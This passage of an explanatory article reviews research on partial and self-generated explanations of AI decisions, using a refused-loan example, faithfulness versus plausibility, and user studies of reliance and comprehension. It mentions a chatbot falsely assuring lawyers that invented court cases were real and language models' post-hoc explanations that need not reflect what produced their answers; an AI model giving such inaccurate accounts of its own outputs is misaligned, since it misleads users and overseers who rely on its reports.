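# How users respond to partial and self-generated explanations of AI behaviour

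## What makes an explanation partial, and what makes it the system's own?

An explanation of an AI system's behaviour is an account of why the system produced a given output, for example why it gave a loan application a low score, flagged a scan or ranked one treatment above another. Applied AI has offered such explanations from the start. MYCIN, a medical research program of the early 1970s, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Systems that learn from data have no such rules to list, and the field of explainable AI exists largely to make up for this. The readers of these explanations are users, who work with a system, and decision subjects, about whom someone else makes decisions using the system. Both usually get a partial explanation, one that omits factors, steps or counter-arguments that bear on the decision. More and more often the explanation is also self-generated,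 meaning that the system itself writes it, whereas older tools computed it by a separate method.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender adds up points and accepts anyone with a total of 0 or more, and an applicant scores as follows.

| Factor | Points | Total if this factor counted for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +40 | −75 |
| Debt | −30 | −5 |
| District | −25 | −10 |
| Short credit history | −20 | −15 |
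| **Total** | **−35** | |

The lender writes to her that she was refused because of her debt. This is true, since debt took off more points than anything else. She clears the debt and applies again with everything else unchanged, but her total is now −5 and the lender refuses her again. She had taken the letter to mean that debt was the only obstacle to the loan, and the letter left out her district and credit history, which would have corrected her.

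The lender could instead have explained the refusal using *feature importance*, which gives each input, or feature, a number for how much it moved the result. For this lender, the points column gives those numbers exactly. Few real models simply add up points, so tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate the numbers. LIME fits a simpler model to the original model's behaviour around one case, and SHAP averages what a feature contributes across combinations of the other features.

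Actual lenders in the United States give shorter explanations. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the "principal reasons" that credit law then required lenders to give after a refusal, in practice no more than four. The official commentary allowed a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It also suggested choosing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who scored at or just above the passing mark. The factors chosen this way are not necessarily the ones whose improvement would change the decision.

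A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Formally, the output was p because certain variables had certain values; if those variables had had other values and all others had stayed the same, the output would have been p′. Several counterfactuals can be true at once. The invented applicant would pass if her income earned 75 points, if she cleared her debt and also had a longer credit history (total +15), or if her district and credit history both stopped counting against her (+10).

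Counterfactuals also leave things out. A person who follows one can rarely keep everything else the same. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone who takes a better-paid job to raise her income also resets her length of employment, which may be another feature in the model. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) stress in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* that a counterfactual also doesn't show how much each feature counted. An applicant told that a higher income would have got her the loan may well conclude that her income was the problem, even if it was the only thing in her favour.

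### The truth and the whole truth

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguish two properties of explanations, using terms from formal logic. *Soundness* ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system. *Completeness* ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation covers the system. Telling a loan applicant "Refused because of your debt" is sound but very incomplete. "We refuse everyone with this much debt" would be unsound, because the lender has no such rule and would approve a richer applicant with the same debt. Designers often give up soundness by presenting a simple rule like this in place of the weighted sum that the system computes. They give up completeness when they show only some of what went into the result.

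The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a checklist for assessing explanation methods, uses soundness in the same sense but defines completeness as how far an explanation generalises to other cases. From here on, completeness has its older meaning.

An explanation can become partial in several ways. The lender may drop all but one factor because the letter has room for only one. A person or program may shorten a full account and lose the credit history. The lender may use the letter to argue a case, listing everything that counted against the applicant and omitting that her income counted strongly for her. Or the lender may withhold the district on purpose. All four can produce the same sentence about debt, so a reader cannot tell from it which one happened.

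A firm may deliberately withhold part of an explanation for good motives as well as bad ones. It may want to protect a trade secret or stop applicants from gaming the score, and a list of every feature in a large model would overwhelm anyone. Barocas and colleagues accept these motives but still see a problem of power, because whoever chooses which true reasons to disclose can choose in their own interest, and the decision subject is poorly placed to notice. For example, a lender could avoid discussing an applicant's district by mentioning only their debt.

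A partial explanation can therefore mislead even when everything in it is true. Xuan and colleagues call what an explanation conveys *explicated* information, and what it does not convey but a reader may wrongly infer from it *unspecified* information. In the applicant's case, the explicated information is that debt counted against her, and the unspecified information is her own inference that clearing it would be enough.

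### When the model writes the explanation

Suppose the lender replaces the point score with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model reads the application, recommends refusal and, when the lender asks why, writes that heavy debt makes repayment less likely. This is a *post-hoc justification*, text written after an answer that argues for it. The statement about debt and repayment may be correct, but it would be just as correct if the model had recommended refusal because of the district.

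Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, note that the supporting detail in a chatbot's reply explains why the answer is right, and not necessarily why the model gave it. *Truthful AI* (2021), a report on AI systems that do not lie, distinguishes *rationalising* explanations, which support a claim, from *process* explanations, which describe how the system came to it. A rationalising explanation may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a sum is correct, because she can check the steps. It is less useful to a loan applicant, who can agree with everything it says about debt and repayment and still not know what to change.

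Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model cannot report the process that produced its output. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts, word by word, a text that fits the request. Nothing in that run looks up the training data, parameters or internal activations that produced the first output. He argues that asking for the answer and explanation together does not help, because although each may influence the other, the explanation still has no access to the mechanism. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they are outside what they appear to explain. As an example, he cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were.

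Sarkar's argument about access is a good reason not to treat a self-generated explanation as a readout of the model's processing. It does not show that such explanations carry no information, so the title of Sarkar's paper claims more than the argument supports. The same trained network produces both the answer and the explanation, so the explanation may track the answer even if the model does not inspect its own processing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations do help to predict their behaviour.

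Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, take a middle position. They doubt that self-explanations are faithful, partly for Sarkar's reason and partly because asking for an explanation can change the answer. They suggest that people who decide with a model's help should treat these explanations as arguments to weigh. They also discuss a mixed case in which a separate method computes the feature importances and a language model puts them into prose. The prose, which is all the reader sees, can omit a factor or add a causal claim that the numbers do not support.

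Two further kinds of text come from *reasoning models*, which write at length before they answer. One is the *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step text itself. The programmer Armin Ronacher observes that the model writes both the trace, in a scratchpad, and the final answer as ordinary text. Because the trace comes before the answer, it can have influenced the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards. However, it may not include everything that influenced the answer.

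Most people never see the trace. Many commercial products instead show a *reasoning summary*, which is a shortened or rewritten version of it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tells developers that the thinking text they receive is "never the raw chain of thought"; it is a summary, and a setting can leave out even that. In the October 2025 version of its *extended thinking* page, the company gave preventing misuse as a reason and said that the summary keeps the key ideas. Readers cannot check whether it does. OpenAI's practice is similar for the models it hosts, but developers who run its downloadable gpt-oss models can display the trace itself, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. A reasoning summary is thus partial in two ways, since the trace may omit something that shaped the answer and the summary omits something from the trace.

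### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Faithfulness* is how far an explanation matches what actually produced the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. An explanation can have either property without the other. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, still the usual reference for this distinction, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticised researchers for repeatedly conflating the two. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, and imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a sensible explanation and mistakes it for the model's actual reasons.

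Readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, they would not need it if they knew how the model worked. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that supposedly highlights the words in a text that a model relied on. It actually highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because the highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the model's wrong answers, even though no highlight would correspond to anything the model had done.

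Language models make the problem worse because they write well, and fluent text tends to seem plausible. Anyone can rate plausibility, but researchers have to estimate faithfulness by indirect tests. These tests can disagree across tasks and models, which is why the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still counts faithfulness as an open problem.

### Trust and reliance

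Trust also needs to be distinguished from reliance. *Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, and *overtrust* is more trust than the system's reliability warrants. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. A loan officer who distrusts a scoring tool may still follow it every time because she has four minutes for each file, while a colleague who trusts it may check every case by hand.

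*Overreliance* means accepting the output when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and researchers have several formulas for scoring a set of such choices. An explanation can increase reliance without making it more appropriate, by leading people to accept more outputs whether they are right or wrong. This runs against the usual expectation that a bad argument should help people recognise a bad answer.

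These definitions don't cover the refused applicant. The refusal was correct under the lender's own rule, so she didn't accept a wrong output. She mistakenly acted on a true explanation as if it were complete. A study that counted only how often people accept wrong answers would miss this mistake, so studies also need to ask decision subjects what they think the reason was and what they would do next.

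### Why something is always left out

Demanding complete explanations would still leave some questions unanswered. The invented lender could easily disclose its whole table, which has only four factors. But the table doesn't explain why the lender takes 25 points off for a district, and any answer to that would invite another why. The psychology paper *How people detect incomplete explanations* starts from the observation that, in theory, one can always elaborate a causal explanation further.

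A second obstacle for large models is their size. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a readable explanation approximates what the model does, and an approximation loses information by definition, so the explanation must fail to match the model on some inputs. They conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees and that the useful question is whether a method is faithful enough for its purpose.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, a preprint, try to turn this into a theorem. They prove that four things cannot all hold: the task is complex, the system performs well, people can read the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. By complete faithfulness they mean that one could compute the probabilities of the system's outputs, as precisely as one liked, from the explanation and the input alone. Since nobody can take in an enormously long text, they let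 length stand in for readability. Leaving aside terms that grow only logarithmically, the result is

*expected log-perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ expected value of C(Y | X)*

Perplexity measures how badly the system predicts the right output, so a good system has a low value. C(Y | X), the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output Y from the input X. As in file compression, a completely faithful explanation could serve as a decoder, rebuilding the right output with the help of a correction that gets shorter as the system gets better. The decoder and correction together cannot be shorter than the shortest program, so the explanation has to be long when the task is complex and the system is good.

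The theorem applies to systems that produce long texts or images, a narrower scope than its title suggests. The inequality sets no useful limit for loan refusals, because a yes-or-no decision is a single bit and has almost no complexity. For a credit model with hundreds of features, the obstacle to a full explanation is that people will not read the whole list.

The practical question is therefore which omissions do harm. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts that matter for the application. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an earlier overview of the field, proposes that systems offer descriptions at several levels, from simple to detailed, because designers who aim only to please readers may make systems persuasive instead of transparent. Neither proposal settles which parts matter, because that depends on what the reader is about to do. An applicant who suspects that the lender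 has confused her with somebody else may need only the word "debt" to see that it has not, but an applicant who is about to spend her savings on clearing the debt needs to know about the other 45 points.

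## How can one measure whether an explanation helped?

The refused applicant would probably have rated the lender's letter highly, because it was short, clear and true, and she could have repeated its reason correctly. Neither her rating nor her recall would have revealed her mistake. Whether an explanation passes a test can therefore depend on what the researcher chooses to measure.

### From formal stand-ins to real work

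Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests into three levels by how close they come to real use. In an *application-grounded* test, the intended readers, such as doctors making diagnoses, do their actual work with the explanation, and the researcher checks whether they do it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the result with how much human-written explanations help on the same task. A *human-grounded* test is cheaper because it uses lay people and a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. A *functionally-grounded* test involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, and treats it as a stand-in for how easily people would understand the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in.

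Most papers on explainable AI don't test their explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had terms such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in their titles or abstracts. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested an explanation method with people.

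The true share is almost certainly higher. Suh and colleagues' published search terms match "user experiment" and "user test" but not "user study", a very common name for this kind of research, and they did not read the other 18,001 papers. They also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which included an evaluation with users. Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold undercount would only bring their figure to 7%. By either estimate, most proposed methods have no evidence from people.

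Existing tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not state how many people took part. In many, the researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with a clearly worse alternative.

### Asking users what they think

Questionnaires are the easiest way to involve people in the evaluation. Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale asks users to rate an explanation, and trust scales ask how far they agree with statements such as "I trust this AI". Trust has long been a goal of the field. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the central objective of the research programme that the American defence agency DARPA began in 2016 and that gave explainable AI much of its momentum.

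Ratings can predict whether people will want to use a system, but they are a poor test of a partial explanation because readers cannot mark it down for an omission they don't know about. Ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. In a study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported more trust in the AI followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but reported trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice and 7% of the variation in how often they used the AI's explanations. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people followed the advice when it was right.

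### Predicting the system and deciding with it

Comprehension questions test whether readers understood what an explanation states, such as which factor lowered an applicant's score the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two harder tasks. In *forward simulation*, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the system's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the system to give a different one. Counterfactual simulation would have revealed the problem with the lender's letter, since most readers would have answered that the applicant should clear her debt.

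These tasks have right answers and do not require experts, but they make people study the explanation, which someone with a decision to make may not bother to do. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether this matters. They showed people 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, a simulated AI advised whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, and its advice was right 75% of the time. The AI explained its advice with either four photographs of meals it considered similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant saw both kinds of explanation.

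In one experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In another, participants judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's advice and its explanations.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
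| **Deciding with the AI's advice** | | |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred the photographs, while those who had to decide for themselves preferred the ingredient lists. But that second group caught fewer of the AI's errors with the lists than with the photographs. A designer who relied on the prediction task would have seen no difference in performance, and one who relied on the second group's preferences would have chosen the worse explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the lists took more effort to check, so people who were free to skip them followed the AI's advice.

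The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is fairly solid, because each person saw both and the researchers got the same main results when they repeated the experiments. Their finding that explanations in general raised accuracy, from 68% to 74%, is weaker, because only 19 people got advice without explanations and the statistical test treated each participant's 24 answers as independent.

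Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding. Eight of them preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers suggest that talking about the explanations made participants think harder about them. It may also have mattered that most of the participants were graduate students, unlike those in the online experiments.

Prediction is still a suitable test for decision subjects, such as loan applicants, because they need to know how the system will respond if they change something. For a loan officer, who has to decide whether the system is right, predicting its output is only a proxy for the task.

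### A hundred answers

Most experiments on users who make decisions with a system's help follow what psychologists call the judge-advisor framework. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a "judge" who receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. In the simplest version, the judge accepts or rejects each answer.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 right. One group of users sees only the answers and accepts 30 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones. Another group also sees explanations and accepts 37 of the right answers and 29 of the wrong ones.

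| Measure | Formula | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers | right accepted ÷ all right | 60% | 74% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers (overreliance) | wrong accepted ÷ all wrong | 54% | 58% |
| False trust | wrong accepted ÷ all accepted | 47% | 44% |
| Correct judgements | (right accepted + wrong rejected) ÷ all answers | 53% | 58% |

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The explanations helped by this measure but did harm by the measure of overreliance. Both measures count the same 29 wrong answers that users accepted, but divide that number by different totals. Users with explanations accepted two more wrong answers but also seven more right ones, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong.

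False trust is the probability that an answer is wrong once a user has accepted it. Overreliance is the share of a system's errors that users accept, so a hospital could use it to estimate how many errors will get past its staff. To judge whether the explanations did more good than harm, one must also decide how bad each kind of mistake is. With the explanations, users rejected seven fewer right answers but accepted two more wrong ones, so the explanations did more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than 3.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

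False trust also depends heavily on how often the system errs. If the chatbot got 900 of 1,000 answers right and users accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would be only 9% without explanations and 8% with them. Users would still accept more than half of the wrong answers.

The same problem arises with real data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice drawn from several types of data, in which explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice was presented one way and by 3.8 when it was presented another way. But when the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The overall gain therefore had to come from people following more of the right advice, and the paper warns against reading it as evidence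 that explanations helped people tell right from wrong.

No single measure has become standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, and only 8 reported *underreliance*, the rejection of correct answers. If a study reports only overreliance, an explanation that made people reject every answer would get a perfect score.

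### Better judgement or just more acceptance?

*Signal detection theory* gives separate measures of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accept any answer. It assumes that users accept an answer if it seems believable enough. Right answers seem more believable on average, but many wrong answers seem just as believable as right ones.

*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average right answer and the average wrong answer on this scale of believability, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, shows how lenient the user is. It is zero for someone who leans neither way and negative for someone who leans towards accepting. If H is the share of right answers accepted and F the share of wrong answers accepted, then

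*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.60) is about 0.25. For the group without explanations, d′ is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, which is barely better than guessing, and c is −0.18. For the group with explanations, d′ is 0.64 − 0.20 = 0.44 and c is −0.42, so the explanations made users both better at judging and more lenient.

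By the same formulas, if the explanations had improved sensitivity without changing leniency, users would have accepted about 24 wrong answers, three fewer than without explanations. The added leniency raised the number to 29. A designer who saw only the rise in overreliance might discard these explanations, but it would be better to keep them and look for a way to make users stricter.

Estimating sensitivity takes a lot of data. With 100 judgements in each group, the rise of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.36, even if every judgement is independent, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Calculating d′ for each participant is difficult when they judge only eight or ten answers, and impossible without a correction when they accept all of them, because z(1) is infinite.

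### What the user thought beforehand

None of these measures accounts for what users would have answered on their own. Suppose that both groups had written down a yes or no before seeing the chatbot's answer. Suppose also that, on the 50 questions the chatbot got wrong, 25 of each group's initial answers were wrong too, and no one changed an answer that matched the chatbot's. Then 25 of the 27 wrong answers accepted by the group without explanations were mistakes users had already made, and the chatbot misled them only twice.

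Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two ratios that count only the cases in which the user's first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

*relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the user was wrong and the advice right*

*relative self-reliance (RSR) = own right answers kept ÷ cases where the user was right and the advice wrong*

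A person who relied perfectly on the advice would score 100% on both. If users' first answers were also right half the time on the questions the chatbot got right, the invented case gives these results.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 5 of 25 (20%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| RSR | 23 of 25 (92%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |

Explanations made users much more willing to let the chatbot correct them and slightly more willing to let it mislead them. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports the same pattern in an experiment. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based only on features, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The size of both effects was very uncertain, with intervals from 0.3% to 32.9% for RAIR and from 1.0% to 24.6% for RSR.

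The ratios leave out cases in which the user and the system make the same mistake. An explanation that revealed such a mistake would be very valuable but would not improve either score. A scheme by Cabitza and colleagues covers all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, but Raees and Papangelis found only two studies that used it.

Researchers who collect a first answer can also estimate how well people could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares a team's results with those of the person or the AI alone, and with the best possible result from combining the information each had. An accuracy of 58% is poor if the best possible result was 90%, but excellent if it was 60%.

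However, asking people to commit to an answer first may change what they do next. It is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes users think before they accept a suggestion, and Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which it produced the most accurate decisions. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this kind of design. Chatbot users usually read the chatbot's answer before forming their own, so these studies may make people look more careful than they are in everyday use.

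### Confidence

Even a user who judges badly may do little damage if she knows that she is unsure, because she can ask a colleague. Researchers therefore also measure whether confidence matches performance. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had participants move a 100-step slider after each problem to show how confident they were in their answer. The simplest measure compares averages:

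*overconfidence = average confidence − share of correct judgements*

If users with explanations reported an average confidence of 80% and judged 58% of the answers correctly, they were overconfident by 22 percentage points. Overconfidence in some judgements can cancel out underconfidence in others, so a stricter test of *calibration* groups the judgements by stated confidence. Of the judgements made with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct, and likewise at every other level.

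Someone who reported 58% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated in this case, but her ratings would not show which judgements to check again. Fernandes and colleagues also measure *metacognitive sensitivity*, the extent to which people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Whereas d′ concerns people's judgements about the system's answers, metacognitive sensitivity concerns their confidence in those judgements.

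### How the design shapes the result

A study's result also depends on whether participants can check the AI's answers. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, distinguish this from difficulty. A maze may be hard to solve, but anyone can follow a finished route and see that it works, whereas a beginner at chess cannot tell whether a suggested move is the best one. They argue that people have little use for an explanation when they can check the answer themselves, but otherwise the explanation is often all they have to judge it by.

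In their own experiment, 162 people labelled data with help from a supposedly intelligent system that in fact guessed at random and was wrong half the time. Some participants also saw explanations designed to justify each guess. They adopted the system's answer more often, were more confident in their final answers and rated their trust higher. These explanations could hardly improve anyone's judgement because they supported right and wrong guesses equally, so the experiment could show how persuasive they were but not whether better ones would help. Buçinca and colleagues ran a fairer test, with explanations that could help people notice the AI's mistakes. In one example, the AI mistook a photograph of churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a participant could spot the mistake by comparing the photograph with the meals presented as similar.

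Researchers also choose the system's error rate. Fernandes and colleagues picked ten problems of which their AI models solved five, and Palod and colleagues also used an AI that was wrong half the time. Frequent errors give researchers enough wrong answers to study and prevent participants from scoring well by accepting everything. They also make the experiment less like ordinary use of a good system, where errors are rare and a long run of correct answers can make people stop checking. Acceptance rates from a study with 50% errors may therefore not apply to a system with 2% errors, even after adjusting for the difference in error rates.

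Participants also need a reason to answer carefully. Buçinca and colleagues paid a flat $2 or $5, Sadeghi and colleagues raffled two €25 gift cards, and Palod and colleagues added 25 cents to the basic fee for each correct judgement. With flat pay, the easiest way to earn the money is to accept whatever the system suggests. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people overrelied less when a correct answer was worth more relative to the effort of finding it, as with an email to one's boss rather than a stranger's tweet. None of the three experiments varied the payment, so they cannot show how much of their participants' overreliance came from a lack of incentive.

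Most participants are lay people or *crowd workers*, who do small paid tasks online, rather than the people who would use these systems at work. This was true of 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Such participants are reasonable for testing a general chatbot, but less so for a tool that advises doctors or loan officers. A professional may notice an error that a crowd worker would miss, is accountable for the result, and may have far less time for each case than the experiment allows. However, specialists are expensive and hard to recruit, and some of the papers that Suh and colleagues examined had only two or three. A sample that small can reveal that a screen is confusing, but it is far too small to estimate how often specialists accept wrong answers.

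## Do people notice what an explanation leaves out?

Comprehension tests usually cover only what an explanation contains, but Xuan and colleagues also asked about what it left out. They recruited 200 crowd workers in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The workers saw explanations from an imaginary home health service that predicts whether someone has a high or low risk of a chronic disease.

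The predictions came from two models trained on real diabetes data, with up to seven features such as glucose, age and body mass index (BMI). About half the participants saw a *logistic regression*, which weights the features and adds them up, much as the invented lender adds up points. The others saw a *decision tree*, a flowchart of questions about the features. Both models are simple enough to explain exactly, so an unfaithful explanation could not be the reason someone misread them.

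Each participant saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and patient. For each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation", and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One statement tested information the explanation gave, and was either true or false. The other tested information it left out, so the correct answer was always "cannot infer". For example, a bar chart of feature importance came with the statement that a higher BMI and age would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart showed how much each feature counted, but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

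| Explanation | What it shows | Correct on explicated information | Correct on unspecified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | Chart of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | Bar chart of how much each feature counts in the model overall | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | Sentence describing a small change that would reverse one person's prediction | 53% | 39% |
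| Model architecture | The whole flowchart or equation | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression coefficients. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so with every explanation type except the counterfactual, people were worse than chance at recognising that the information was missing.

People were almost as confident about information the explanations left out (67 on average) as about information that was included (72). When the information was included, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not, for all four types. When it was left out, people who answered wrongly were more confident for feature importance and model architecture, and there was no clear difference for the other two types. A technical background helped people understand what the explanations contained but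 made no significant difference to whether they recognised what was missing. More education helped with both.

### From "change this" to "this matters most"

According to one counterfactual explanation, a person predicted to be at high risk would have been predicted to be at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29. Participants then had to judge whether BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors in that person's result. The explanation does not contain enough information to answer this, but Xuan and colleagues report that people tended to assume the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones.

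The mistake probably starts when a reader sees that the sentence mentions two of the seven factors. She learns, correctly, that changing those two would reverse the result, but then infers that they produced it, although the others also contributed. From there she concludes that the two contributed the most.

Suppose the model labels anyone with 100 points or more as high-risk, and this person has 105: 60 for age, 25 for glucose and 20 for BMI. If slightly better readings lowered the glucose score by four points and the BMI score by two, the total would be 99 and the prediction would change to low risk. Age contributes more than glucose and BMI together, but the counterfactual would not mention age if the software suggested only changes people can make, as the software in this study was meant to do.

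A patient who wants to reverse the prediction can still follow the advice if she makes this mistake, but it would badly mislead a doctor who is checking whether the model gives too much weight to age. The study measured what people believed, not what they would have done, so it cannot show how often the mistake would have caused harm.

### Were the easiest explanations the most misleading?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that people over-interpret the explanations they understand easily. Participants rated the decision surface and feature importance as the easiest to understand. They did best on the information these two explanations contained and, by the estimates above, worst on the information they left out. The researchers suggest that once people learn that a feature affects a prediction, confirmation bias leads them to assume it is the main one. They also connect the result to the *illusion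 of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how something works.

The evidence that ease of understanding causes over-interpretation is weaker than it looks. Only the counterfactual explanation differed significantly from the other types in how well people recognised what was missing. People did about as badly with the model architecture as with the two easy charts, although they found the architecture by far the hardest to understand. If ease were the cause, they should have over-interpreted it least. Participants who understood the contents best were also not significantly better or worse at recognising what was missing.

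Another possibility is that people notice an omission when an explanation seems to lack detail. Participants were least likely to agree that the counterfactual was "sufficiently detailed", rating it about one point lower than the decision surface on a seven-point scale. They also recognised its limits more often than those of any other type. A chart may look more complete than a single sentence. The study compared only four types of explanation, which is too few to distinguish between these two accounts.

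However, the format of the explanation does seem to matter. In the decision-tree group, the decision surface and the counterfactual were tested with the same statement, that BMI and glucose were the most influential factors. In the paper's regression, the odds of correctly answering "cannot infer" were about 2.3 times as high with the counterfactual as with the decision surface, a difference that the statement's wording cannot explain.

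### Imagining more than is there

Kulesza and colleagues had earlier varied completeness and soundness separately. Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to up to eight songs that a working music recommender chose for them, and received paper sheets explaining the choices. The recommender found 15 listeners with tastes similar to the participant's, picked artists those listeners played, and then used 100 decision trees to predict which songs the participant would like.

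The researchers made the explanations less complete by showing fewer of the similar listeners and removing an overview of the whole process. They made the explanations less sound by explaining each song with a simpler model than the recommender used, in the extreme case a rule about one feature, such as loudness. One group received explanations that were high on both completeness and soundness, one group medium on both, and two groups high on one and low on the other.

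After each song, a researcher asked why the participant thought the system had recommended it. The researchers used these answers and a final questionnaire to score each participant's *mental model*, their picture of how the system worked, from 0 to 10. Three of the four best scores came from people whose explanations were both sound and complete, while some of the worst came from people whose explanations were sound but incomplete. The two groups with the most complete explanations also named fewer features that the recommender did not use, an average of 4.6 against 6.3 for the others. Completeness therefore seemed to help more than soundness, but each group had only four or five people, so the result is worth following up rather than treating as an estimate of the effect.

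Even a complete list did not prevent mistakes. All participants had a sheet listing every song feature the recommender could use, yet every one of them at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One woman who had read the sheet several times still asked whether the computer took lyrics into account, then read it again and decided that it probably didn't. Xuan and colleagues' participants, by contrast, mostly failed to notice that information was missing.

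Participants also had trouble telling what kind of fault an explanation had. They rated the explanations' accuracy and completeness separately on 21-point scales, but the two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average. People given complete but oversimplified explanations even rated them as slightly more accurate than complete, though the opposite was true. They did sense that something was wrong, since this group gave the three lowest trust scores. One of them couldn't understand why the explanation repeatedly mentioned loudness but never energy.

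### From single cases to the whole model

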